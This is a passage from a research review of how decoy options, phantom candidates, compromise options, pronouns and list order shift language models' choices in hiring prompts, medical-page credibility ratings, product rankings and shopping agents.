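| Better than the target on both skills, but not than the competitor | 4, 7 | No | Often helps the target |

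The second and third rows matter most because they show that the shift depends on which candidate dominates the new one, as it does in people. A decoy dominated by the competitor helped the competitor, and a candidate worse than both did little for either. If any extra candidate had helped the target, the cause could have been the longer list or the additional option label.

The maps also help explain the mechanical engineer result, because GPT-4 did choose the target significantly more often when the third candidate had a PhD like the target instead of a master's degree. In general, when one qualification was a degree, the strongest decoys had the same degree as the target. When both qualifications were measured in years, the strongest decoys were worse than the target on both.

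One possible reason for the difference is that dominance is less obvious with degrees. Six years of experience is clearly more than five, but an employer might prefer an engineer with a master's degree to one with a doctorate. If the two candidates have the same degree, only their experience differs, and the comparison is easy. This would fit Huber, Payne and Puto's 2014 argument that a decoy works only if the chooser can see that it is inferior.

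The attraction effect was confined to fairly small regions of the map for GPT-3.5 and varied little in size. It was more spread out and more variable for GPT-4, so a wider range of candidates could act as decoys. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect when the third candidate was a serious contender.

### Better candidates who cannot be hired

The last row of the table describes a phantom decoy, an option that is better than the target but unavailable, such as a better model marked "sold out" in a shop window. Experiments have found that phantom decoys can lead people to choose the target, even though the decoy makes the target look worse. In the hiring prompt, the phantom candidate had no work permit.

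Phantom candidates, which were listed but unavailable, shifted both language models' choices in the same direction as people's, though less consistently than inferior candidates did. A model that applied the prompt's rules would have ignored the phantom and chosen between the other two. Lists of products and applicants often include options that are out of stock or ineligible, and deleting these before the model sees the list is safer than marking them as unavailable.

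### Pronouns and warnings

A third experiment replaced "their" with "his" or "her" in the candidates' descriptions. The target and the competitor had opposite genders, and the decoy could have either. On GPT-3.5, a decoy of the target's gender helped the target significantly more than one of the other gender. The pronoun is irrelevant to the job, but it makes the decoy more similar to the candidate who shares it, which may make the two easier to compare.

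Valkanova and Yordanov write that the decoy helped on GPT-3.5 only if it shared the target's gender, but also that a male target almost always gained from a decoy of either gender. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though under both, women fared worse in some cases. In two occupations, adding an inferior man reduced the superior woman's chances. On GPT-4, there was no significant difference on average. Gender made no difference to the decoy's effect in half of the jobs, and in the others the decoy worked better when its gender matched both the target's gender and the occupation's dominant gender.

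These results complicate tests for discrimination. A model might appear to favour men only because the pool includes more men, some of whom are decoys for others. An auditor who compares hiring rates by gender would need to check the composition of the choice sets before attributing a difference to the candidates' pronouns.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried warning the models. In a passage placed right after the description of the recruiter's role, they explained ordinary and phantom decoys, gave an example with three interpreters, and advised the model to settle on its criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore dominated and ineligible ones, and take its time. The warning did not significantly change either model's average bias, and neither did replacing the description of the recruiter with three others, which ranged from a single short sentence to a paragraph about impartiality.

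This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. The comparison rests on six jobs, and with so few, a paired t-test reaches the 1% level only if *t* exceeds about 4, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The values were 1.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for GPT-4. On GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists and slightly increased it for other jobs. The prompt also required a single-letter answer, so the model could not write out the pairwise comparisons recommended in the warning.

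### Is the shift a mistake?

Economists' standard objection to treating the attraction effect as an error is that an option nobody wants can still be informative. A recruiter who meets a third nurse with 2 years of clinical decision-making and 5 of patient care learns something about the available applicants, and may also guess that the job attracts people who are strong in patient care because it calls for them. If this changes the recruiter's beliefs about the job or the market, it is reasonable to choose differently.

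The hiring prompt deals with part of this objection by stating that the two skills are equally important. A model that follows the instruction has no reason to infer their importance from the applicants. But "equally important" does not settle how to compare a year of one skill with a year of the other. One common method is to rate each candidate from 0 to 1 on each skill, with 0 for the weakest candidate in the set and 1 for the strongest, and then add the two ratings:

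score = (*d* − *d*min) / (*d*max − *d*min) + (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min)

Here *d* is a candidate's years of decision-making and *p* their years of patient care. With two candidates, the target scores 0 + 1 and the competitor 1 + 0, so they tie. The decoy extends the range of decision-making from 3–6 years to 2–6. The target now scores 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, while the competitor still scores 1. A recruiter who gives both skills equal weight and uses this rule throughout will therefore show an attraction effect.

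The symmetry of the maps is also consistent with this explanation. A decoy below the competitor, with 5 and 2 years, extends the range of patient care instead and gives the competitor the higher score. A candidate with 2 years of each extends both ranges and preserves the tie. The rule therefore predicts the first three rows of the table correctly.

It fails on the fourth. A phantom with 4 and 7 years extends the range of patient care upwards, which lowers the target's score to 0.75 and leaves the competitor's at 1. The rule therefore predicts that the phantom will help the competitor, or have no effect if the recruiter leaves ineligible candidates out of the calculation. But phantoms often helped the target. The mechanical engineer is also a problem for the rule, because a decoy with 2 years of experience produces the same ranges whether it has a master's degree or a PhD. Range scaling may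 explain some of the effect in these models, but probably not all of it.

A decoy that stays inside the existing ranges would be a cleaner test. For the nursing job, only two candidates within both ranges are worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. Both have 3 years of decision-making, and they have 4 and 5 years of patient care. The hiring maps show their results only as shades of colour, and the text does not report them separately. In people, as described earlier, decoys inside the ranges had a much smaller effect than decoys that extended a range.

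The prompt could also supply the missing information in both conditions by stating that one year of either skill is worth the same to the employer and that applicants typically have between 1 and 8 years of each. The target and the competitor would then tie at nine total years, whoever else applied, and any systematic shift towards the target would be a mistake by the standard set in the prompt. Simonson and Tversky did something similar when they showed students all the microwave ovens before the choice.

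Another way to hold the information constant is to describe the inferior candidate in both conditions but make that person eligible in only one. However, ineligible candidates also influence these models, so the comparison could hide part of the effect it is meant to measure. A duplicate CV avoids this problem. If the model knows that two records belong to one person and the older one is out of date, the older record gives no information about the other applicants and should not affect the choice.

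### Decoys among medical pages

The objection is weaker where there is a right answer. Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked crowdsourced participants to judge the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments. The participants saw the pages in a simulated web search, some with a decoy among the results and some without. Liu and He then repeated the experiment with several widely used language models.

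The target in this experiment was a page with misinformation, and the decoy was a page with more obvious misinformation. A reader who has just seen an outlandish claim may find a milder false claim more believable. The experiment measured credibility ratings, not choices, so the regularity rule does not apply, and the effect is an increase in the target's rating.

Liu and He found the effect in both people and models, but it appeared in more of the topics and conditions for the models. Larger and more recent models were generally more accurate and consistent at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate misinformation higher when it appeared with a more blatant example.

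An effect can be detected in more conditions without being larger. People disagree a good deal about credibility, which can make a small shift in their average rating hard to detect. A shift of the same size will be detectable in a model that gives nearly the same rating every time. The larger models' greater consistency may therefore explain part of the difference between them and both the human raters and the smaller models.

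One false page is no evidence that another is true, so the information objection cannot justify the higher rating as a judgment about medicine. It could still explain how raters use the scale. After seeing a worse page, a rater may reserve the lowest rating for it and move the milder page up, without believing the milder page any more than before. An experiment would have to define each point on the scale or ask whether a specific claim is true to rule this out. The distinction matters less to a search service that ranks pages by their ratings, because the milder false page moves up the list either way.

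### Agents and newer models

In these experiments the model read a prompt and returned a letter or a rating. Kevin Bösch's *Biased Decisions of Large Language Models* (2025) extended the research to computer control agents, which view and operate a graphical interface. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites Bösch's paper as showing that the decoy effect carries over to such agents. Bösch is also an author of the later paper, so the citation is not an independent assessment. The reported result suggests that the effect is not limited to tidy lists of numbers in a prompt, but a single positive report cannot establish how common the effect is across shops, products and models.

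Very few attraction tests use models released in 2025 or 2026, and even recent papers may test older models. Goel (2026), in *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios*, examined the decoy effect and four other biases in GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), which tested whether giving a model a personality changes its biases, included a decoy question among many other items. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for attraction and three other context effects. Itzhak and colleagues studied decoys in product choices, using models from 2023 and earlier. Rajput and colleagues tested a current commercial model but did not use dominated options.

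The results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the models in the medical study show that a language model can have an attraction effect, and that the effect persisted from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It's unclear whether the assistants of late 2026 still show it, because several generations of models have followed and many of them reason at length before answering, whereas none of the hiring prompts allowed any written reasoning.

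The main experiment by Halimeh and colleagues gives some idea of what reasoning might do, although it did not include decoys. They ran 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery shop, where each agent chose one product from each of six categories. The agents used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some agents saw the shop with a product already selected in each category, some saw a message appealing to social influence, and the rest saw neither.

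Both interventions had large effects. According to the fitted statistical model, a typical agent without reasoning chose the promoted product about 50% of the time in the plain shop, 92% when it was preselected and 96% with the social message. With high reasoning, the rate fell to about 86% for preselection but rose to about 98% for the social message. The drop occurred mainly in the larger models, and the rise mainly in the smaller ones.

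It is hard to predict from this how reasoning would change the attraction effect. An agent that compares the options in pairs could identify the decoy as inferior and drop it before choosing, as the hiring study's warning advised. But Simonson found that people who expected to justify their choices tended to show a stronger attraction effect, since being better than the decoy is an easy reason to give. A model that writes out reasons before it answers may use the same reason. Running the hiring prompts on a current model at both reasoning settings would be enough to test this.

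## The compromise effect and other effects of a third option

A compromise test adds an option that someone could reasonably choose, unlike a decoy, because no option dominates another. In the nursing job example, the target has 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and the competitor has 6 and 3. A third candidate with 1 and 8 has the same total experience and puts the target in the middle on both skills.

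The model may also choose the third candidate, so a compromise effect appears as a rise in the target's relative share, which compares the target only with the competitor.

### Signs of compromise in GPT-4

In the maps from their hiring study, Valkanova and Yordanov saw strong indications of a compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. The target was more likely to be chosen when the third candidate had values of 1 and 8 or, in the jobs that required a degree, a postdoc and 2 years of experience.

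The newcomer with 1 and 8 resembles the target more than the competitor, so one would expect it to take choices mainly from the target. The range-scaling rule from the previous section doesn't explain the target's gain either, because the newcomer extends the range of both skills and all three candidates then score exactly 1.

Valkanova and Yordanov also found that the target was chosen much less often when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three, and they suggest that this candidate acted as the compromise. This is much weaker evidence, because the prompt asked for "extensive expertise in both competencies", so a model that prefers a nurse with 4 years of one skill and 5 of the other may just be following instructions. A preference for balance can't explain the target's gain in the first case, because the target and the competitor are mirror images and equally balanced.

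### Near-copies

In the similarity effect, a new option takes share mainly from the option it resembles. Debreu's classic example adds a second recording of a Beethoven symphony to a choice between the first recording and a piece by Debussy. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes the best-known explanation, Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which a chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats. The two Beethoven recordings share nearly all their features, so the chooser mostly keeps or discards them together, and they compete with each other rather than with the Debussy.

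Rajput and colleagues tested this on Jev, the commercial model that sorts messages into categories. They started with the right category and the strongest wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. With two options, the right category had a probability of 0.656. If independence had held and Jev had given the paraphrase the same weight as the original, that probability would have dropped to about 0.49. Under elimination by aspects, it would have stayed at 0.656, and the two wordings would have split the rest equally. It fell to 0.640, and the paraphrase received about a third of the remainder. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original.

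A category that merely resembled the wrong answer also took probability from it, which shifted the log odds towards the right answer by 0.10, or by 0.18 when the new category came first in the list. A category resembling the right answer had no detectable effect on the odds when it came last. Rajput and colleagues do not establish why the effect appeared only for the wrong answer. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that independence also fails in two other decision models.

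Obeying independence also has a drawback. Rajput and colleagues ran the paraphrase test on Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and so nearly obeys the rule. The paraphrase raised the combined odds of the two wrong wordings by about 75%, although it added no new answer. A model with a similarity effect can handle duplicates more sensibly than one without it.

### Decoys that hurt the target

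Sometimes a dominated decoy makes the target less popular, which researchers call the repulsion effect. This is the opposite of the attraction effect, so the two can cancel out in an average over many decoys or list orders. In the hiring study, GPT-3.5 showed the repulsion effect when the target came first and the decoy last.

Xie and colleagues tested several GPT models for all four effects (similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise). They used prompts designed to elicit choice probabilities, then mapped the effects to compare them with people's. The models consistently showed all four effects, though the models' maps differed somewhat from the human ones. When asked for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use an assistant, the models again gave answers that depended on the other options.

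If a model shows both attraction and repulsion, whether a decoy helps or hurts the target must depend on something else, such as the distance between the decoy and the target. The study is the broadest test of these effects in language models, and it supports the claim that a compromise effect can occur in GPT models. However, the published account is a conference abstract that does not give model versions, numbers of trials or effect sizes.

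A third option can also affect preferences when both of the original options dominate it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models, all available in June 2026 and answering without written reasoning, to choose between investments. The added asset had a lower expected return and a higher risk than both of the others. Adding it changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original assets, but the order of preference stayed fairly stable, so the change could alter a choice only where a model was already close to indifferent. The study's index measures the size of the change, not its direction, so the result cannot be classified as attraction or repulsion.

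### People and their digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the attraction and compromise effects on newly written problems in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. In their study, a digital twin is a language model that answers on behalf of a particular person. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics, then asked it to answer new questions as that person would.

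For the context effects, 501 people and their 501 twins each made three imaginary purchases from written descriptions of price and quality. One purchase had two options, another added a decoy, and the third added an extreme option. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, and the order of the three purchases varied. The table gives the estimated effect, in log-odds, of the third option on choices of the target.

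| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

The statistical model codes the two-option choice as −1 and the three-option choice as +1, so the effect of adding the third option is twice the coefficient. For a person evenly divided between two products, the decoy would raise the probability of choosing the target from 50% to about 59%. The twins showed no attraction effect, and the extreme option made them significantly less likely to choose the target.

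The twins showed neither effect. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the twins are more rational than people, but the data allow other explanations. In the fitted model, a twin's odds of choosing the target were about 17 times a person's, so most twins probably chose it even without a decoy, which left little room for a decoy to increase its share.

The compromise result is harder to interpret because the analysis uses the target's share of all choices, a measure that would also miss the effect in the camera experiment. The people in this study may have behaved like the camera buyers. Their middle option kept its share when a third option was added, so if many of them chose the extreme option, the middle option must have gained on its original competitor. The twins' negative result may likewise mean only that many of them switched to the extreme option. Distinguishing between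 these readings would require the target's share relative to its original competitor.

In a further, unplanned analysis, people who took longer to choose did show a significant compromise effect, even by the total-share measure. This fits Simonson's view that people arrive at the middle option by looking for a choice they can defend.

New problems matter because a language model may have read about the old ones. In another part of the same project, Peng and colleagues tested whether people tend to keep a preselected option, using the original wording of a famous organ donation problem and a slightly altered problem about green energy. On organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect (0.92 on the same scale), while the people showed no detectable effect (0.09). On green energy, the people showed the effect (0.50), but the twins showed no significant effect (0.14). The twins had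 apparently reproduced the published finding instead of predicting what these people would do. A model that shows an attraction effect with the beers of 1982 could also be reproducing a published finding.

The study is only indirect evidence about shopping assistants, because a twin predicts a person's choice rather than recommending a product. But across the whole project, the twins' answers were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The twins' purchases may therefore reveal a good deal about how GPT-4.1 itself chooses.

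### Adding up ranks

There is also a theoretical reason why one effect can appear without the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) analyses a chooser who ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the ranks, giving more weight to attributes that receive more attention.

Suppose a recruiter gives the two nursing skills equal attention. With two candidates, the better one on each skill gets 2 points and the other gets 1, so the target and the competitor tie at 3. With three candidates, the points for each skill are 3, 2 and 1. The table lists the points for decision-making first, then patient care.

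| Candidate | Third candidate has 2 and 5 years (decoy) | Third candidate has 1 and 8 years (extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 3 and 6 years | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Competitor, 6 and 3 years | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Third candidate | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The decoy ranks between the target and the competitor on patient care, which widens the target's lead on that skill from one point to two. The competitor's lead on decision-making is still one point, so the target comes out ahead. The extreme candidate widens neither lead, and all three candidates tie.

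Unequal attention doesn't help the middle candidate. If decision-making has weight *w* and patient care has weight *v*, the totals with the extreme candidate are:

target = 2*w* + 2*v*

competitor = 3*w* + *v*

extreme candidate = *w* + 3*v*

The target's total is always halfway between the other two candidates' totals, so it can never be higher than both. If the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to its total, the target cannot be chosen most often.

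Basu Mallik and colleagues define the compromise effect as occurring when the middle option becomes the most popular, which is a stricter requirement than a gain on the original competitor. Their rule allows small gains of that sort. If decision-making counts twice as much as patient care, the target's relative share rises from 4/9 (44%) to 6/13 (46%). But the rule could not produce the camera result, in which the middle option received half of the choices. It also gives the decoy too many choices, a quarter of the total in the example above, compared with about 2% in Huber and colleagues' experiment.

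A different scale of points can produce both effects, but Basu Mallik and colleagues point out that the steps between ranks would have to be unequal. If the three ranks earn 3, 2.5 and 1 points, the target beats each extreme 5 to 4, and it still beats the competitor when the third candidate is the decoy. On this scale, moving from last place to second earns more than moving from second to first, which resembles the extremeness aversion that Simonson and Tversky proposed.

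A shopper can also show a compromise effect without an attraction effect. One who always takes the middle-priced beer will show a compromise effect when a $3.40 beer joins the $1.80 and $2.60 ones. If the third beer instead costs $2.00 and scores 40, it is worse on both price and score than the $1.80 beer, which scores 50. The same shopper will buy this decoy, and the target gains nothing. Nobody has shown that language models use either of these rules. But the examples show that neither effect in a model implies the other, so researchers have to test for each.

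### Few tests of the middle option

The evidence on the compromise effect in language models is thin. It consists mainly of patterns on the maps for two OpenAI models from 2023, a conference abstract, and an experiment on simulated shoppers that did not separate the target's gain over its competitor from the choices lost to the new option. None of these covers a model released in 2026.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) included a middle option but did not test for a compromise effect. Web agents signed up for a newspaper subscription with three tiers. The GPT-4o agent took the middle tier in 2 of 23 subscriptions, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent in 3 of 30, and the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in none of 27. Claude mostly took the cheapest tier and Gemini the most expensive digital one. These agents had no general habit of picking the middle, but they could still have had a compromise effect. They might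 have picked the middle tier even less often if the cheapest tier had been the only alternative, and they never faced that choice.

The survey example in *Measuring the Machine* runs counter to the compromise effect. Adding "not at all important" to the answers should make "not very important" more attractive, because it is no longer the most extreme answer on its side. Instead, the addition roughly halved the probability of "not very important". This is one example from a survey with an ordered scale, so it may not carry over to products.

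Newer models have made many choices among three options, but for other purposes. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4, on hotel bookings in New York, using 1,800 tasks with two hotels and 1,800 with three. Kireyev used the three-hotel tasks to check whether the models' price preferences held when there were more than two options, and they largely did. He drew the pairs and triples separately and changed the prices each time a hotel appeared, so the tasks don't show the same two hotels with and without a third.

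Kireyev also used preferences estimated from the pairs to predict what some of the models would choose from five hotels. The predictions were right 42–52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Preferences from pairs therefore carry over considerably to longer lists. The errors could come from context effects, inconsistent choices or flaws in the statistical model.

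## The order of candidates in a list

A shop or streaming service with a million items cannot fit them all into a prompt, so it usually makes recommendations in two stages. First, a conventional recommender, trained on records of what people bought or watched, retrieves perhaps 20 or 100 candidates for a user. A language model then ranks the candidates, which it receives as a numbered list along with the user's recent choices. The prompt has to list the candidates in some order, even though they have no natural one.

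### Why a list creates an order effect

A conventional ranker computes each item's score from the user's history and that item alone, then sorts the scores:

score of item *i* = *f*(user, *i*)

The formula does not use the order of the items, so order can matter only for breaking ties. But a language model that reads the whole list computes every score from the entire prompt, as in the beer example, so swapping two items may change any of the scores.

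A language model can avoid position effects by scoring each candidate in a separate prompt, but it has to read the user's history again for every candidate. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, add that a model reading one CV at a time cannot compare the applicants. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, compared separate questions with a single question listing all the candidates, using decision models, the class that includes Jev, to rank search results. Separate questions cost at least twice as much as a single question for the shortest passages, but only 1–7% more for long documents.

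### Moving the right film down the list

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated the effect in recommendations, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*. They gave GPT-3.5 the films a person had watched, or the video games that person had reviewed, and asked it to rank 20 more titles. One was the person's next choice, and the other 19 were random. They put the person's next choice first, sixth, eleventh, sixteenth or last in the list and measured the model's accuracy at each position.

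Their measure, NDCG, gives more credit the higher the right title ranks. With one right title at rank *r*, the credit is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. Accuracy varied with the title's place in the prompt and dropped sharply when the title was among the last few.

*Beyond Utility* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, and compared them with six conventional recommenders. The four datasets covered beauty products, sports goods, films and musicians. Most of the language models became less accurate as the right item moved down the list, while the conventional recommenders stayed fairly steady. The conventional recommenders' results varied a little only because the right item was at different places for different users.

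Mistral 7B was the exception. Its accuracy was stable on the first three datasets, but it favoured items near the end of the list on LastFM, the music dataset. The stable results are hard to interpret because 12–23% of Mistral's recommendations on those three datasets were items that did not exist. The figure was only 4% on LastFM, so its preference for later items is more credible.

Jiang and colleagues summarized the effect by comparing accuracy when the right item is always first with accuracy when its place is random:

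bias = log(1 − accuracy at a random place) − log(1 − accuracy in first place)

Accuracy here is the share of users for whom the right item reaches the top five. GPT-3.5 scored 0.517 on beauty products when the other candidates were random. If the score uses natural logarithms, putting the right item first reduced the share of misses by about 40%. When the other candidates came from conventional recommenders, GPT-3.5 scored 0.228, a reduction of about 20%. The four conventional recommenders in the second comparison scored exactly zero.

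### Measuring the effect in ranks

A comparison with first place misses any differences among the other places. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-powered Recommendations with Personalized Information*, proposed a measure that covers the whole list, called mean absolute position bias. The researcher moves the right item through every place, records the rank the model gives it each time, and calculates how far these ranks are from their own mean on average. If the list has *M* places and *r*ⱼ is the item's rank when it stands in place *j*, then

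bias for one list = (1/*M*) Σⱼ |*r*ⱼ − mean rank|

The published score is the average over all lists.

In a shortened example, one film in a list of ten appears in only four different positions, and the model ranks it 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 6th. The mean rank is 3, and the four ranks differ from it by 2, 1, 0 and 3 places, an average of 1.5.

The measure does not show which positions the model favours. Ranks of 6, 3, 2 and 1 would also give 1.5, although the film would then do best at the end of the list. Scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable either, because a model that copied the input order would score 2.5 on a 10-item list and 5 on a 20-item list.

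Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B after training it further to rank recommendations. It scored 0.97 on news articles, 0.98 on food products and 1.49 on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. When they added a summary of the user's tastes and a guess at how the user would see each item, the scores fell to 0.84, 0.81 and 1.11, and accuracy hardly changed.

Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, found something similar when GPT-4o mini simulated film viewers. The right film's position in the list affected the model's accuracy less when the prompt described the viewer's tastes in a structured profile than when it only listed past films. A likely reason is that with a clearer description of what the user wants, fewer candidates seem about equally good, so their order matters less.

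### Longer lists and closer candidates

Another way to measure the effect is to give a model the same candidates in two orders and compare the rankings. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of items:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half of the pairs have switched order. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B lists of films to rank, first in a random order and then in reverse. Tau fell from 0.67 for 10 films to 0.55 for 20 and 0.47 for 30, so about one pair in six switched in the lists of 10 and just over one in four in the lists of 30. For books, tau fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

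Some of that disagreement may come from randomness in how the model writes its answer. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), a later study by the same researchers, removed this randomness by reading the rankings from token probabilities. The study gave three small open models each list in 20 different orders. With 25 candidates, tau averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, so the rankings from two orders of the same list disagreed, on average, on 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs of candidates.

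Long lists can also strengthen the preference for early places. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models between 5 and 160 candidates in tasks such as picking the right document or diagnosis. As the lists grew, the models chose the first candidates more often and had more trouble finding a right answer near the end. The shift remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers cannot explain it.

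Longer text was not the main cause of the steady decline in accuracy with more candidates. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding candidates, Llama 3.1 8B became about one point more accurate on the document task, averaged over the amounts of added text. Its accuracy fell 6.5 points on the diagnosis task, but not in the same steady pattern.

Order mattered more in the pricing study when the products were identical, but the evidence from longer lists is mixed on whether order matters more when candidates are hard to tell apart. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's bias score was less than half as large with retrieved rivals as with random ones, although retrieved rivals should be closer to the right item. When Liu and colleagues switched to a better retriever, Qwen's score rose slightly for news and food and fell slightly for Yelp. Changing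 the mix of popular and obscure films made little difference to Llama's consistency. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of closeness, because the users or the retrieved lists changed too.

The favoured places also depend on the model. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three small models in the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, favoured films in later places. *Ranked by Position* (2026) describes a language model ranker that favoured places a little before the middle over the first and last places. The average rank it gave an irrelevant film differed by 3.09 between the film's best and worst places, compared with 0.06 for a ranker designed to ignore order. A test that compares only the first and last places could miss such a pattern.

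### Models of 2026

Lyu and Xia (2026) measured the effect of order most directly on current systems, in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*. They tested Jev and OpenAI Decisions, a similar service running on GPT-6 Luna. They gave each system a customer's last ten purchases or reviews on Amazon and had it rank films and TV programmes that might come next. One candidate was the actual next item, and the others came from the top of a conventional recommender's list. They gave each system every list in three random orders and counted how often the actual next item entered or left the system's top ten between two orders.

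| Measure | Jev | OpenAI Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right item enters or leaves the top ten, 20 candidates | 26.8% | 34.9% |
| Right item enters or leaves the top ten, 200 candidates | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| Average change in NDCG, 20 candidates* | 0.176 | 0.221 |
| Average change in NDCG, 200 candidates* | 0.157 | 0.260 |

*Only for users whose right item reached the top ten in at least one order.

With 20 candidates, a ranker that shuffled the items at random would produce a change in 50% of comparisons, so 26.8% and 34.9% are large. The rates for 200 candidates are low mainly because the right item seldom reached the top ten in any order. When it did, the changes were about as large as in short lists. A change of 0.167 in NDCG equals a drop from third place to seventh. Repeating a request in the same order gave stable rankings, which rules out random variation as the main cause of the changes.

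Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders, but this is weak evidence against a position effect. Random orders put the right item near the top of the prompt equally often, so even a model that ranked purely by position would have about the same average accuracy under each of them. Similarly, in the 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, one correction method gave items at every place in the prompt a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five, yet the rankings from different orders barely agreed, with tau below 0.13.

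Gruber's experiment can detect a preference for passages near the top of the list from average accuracy, because one of its two orders was not random. A keyword search supplied up to 100 passages for each scientific claim, with the best matches first. The models ranked the passages in that order and again after a shuffle. If a model favors passages near the top, shuffling should make it less accurate.

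| Ranker | NDCG in search order | NDCG after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |
| Keyword search alone | 0.679 | – |

After shuffling, Perplexity's older model and Drex Max did worse than the keyword search they were meant to improve on. Drex Max scored 0.793 when it was given the passages one at a time, so it could judge them well enough. In a pilot test with only 20 passages per claim, shuffling changed the scores of three models by at most 0.016, which again suggests that the effect depends on the length of the list. Across 35 collections of queries, Perplexity's newer model lost 0.015 on average.

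GPT-6 Luna lost no accuracy in this test, although its rankings of films and programmes changed considerably with the order of the candidates. These results are compatible because a model can lack a general preference for early places and still rank particular items differently when the order changes. Ranking films is also harder, because a customer's history gives only weak clues to the next film and many candidates will be nearly tied, whereas a passage either bears on a scientific claim or does not. Luna also rounds its probabilities, which creates exact ties, but Lyu and Xia found largely the same pattern after allowing for these ties.

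Shorter comparisons suggest that the strongest models have little overall preference for one position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.192 for the small Qwen3 8B. These are averages over pairs, so they have the same limitation as average accuracy, and choosing from a list of 20 products is a harder task.

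Written reasoning does not reliably remove the effect of list order. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on musical instruments. The model ranked the right product noticeably higher when that product was listed first than when it was listed tenth or twentieth. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but did little to reduce their preference for early candidates. Lyu and Xia did not vary the order for GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate ranker in their study, so their figures of 27% and 35% may not apply to the strongest current chat models.

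In practice, candidates often reach the model in the retriever's order rather than in random order. If the retriever underrates a product and the model favours early places, the product's low position puts it at a further disadvantage, even though the model's task is to correct the retriever's mistakes. Gruber argues that relying on the retriever's order does no harm because a good retriever is mostly right, but this holds only for average accuracy, not for every item.

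## Position on shopping pages and in agent markets

Unlike a list, a shopping page has rows and columns, and a language model might not treat the top-left corner as the start. The products also differ in price, rating and number of reviews, and some carry tags such as "Sponsored". An experiment on shopping pages has to separate the effect of position from the effects of these other differences.

### Eight products in a grid

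Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES to test how AI agents choose among product listings. Each page shows eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent is a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. It receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person, then writes out its reasons and puts one product in the cart. It cannot open a product's page, so the test covers only the choice among listings.

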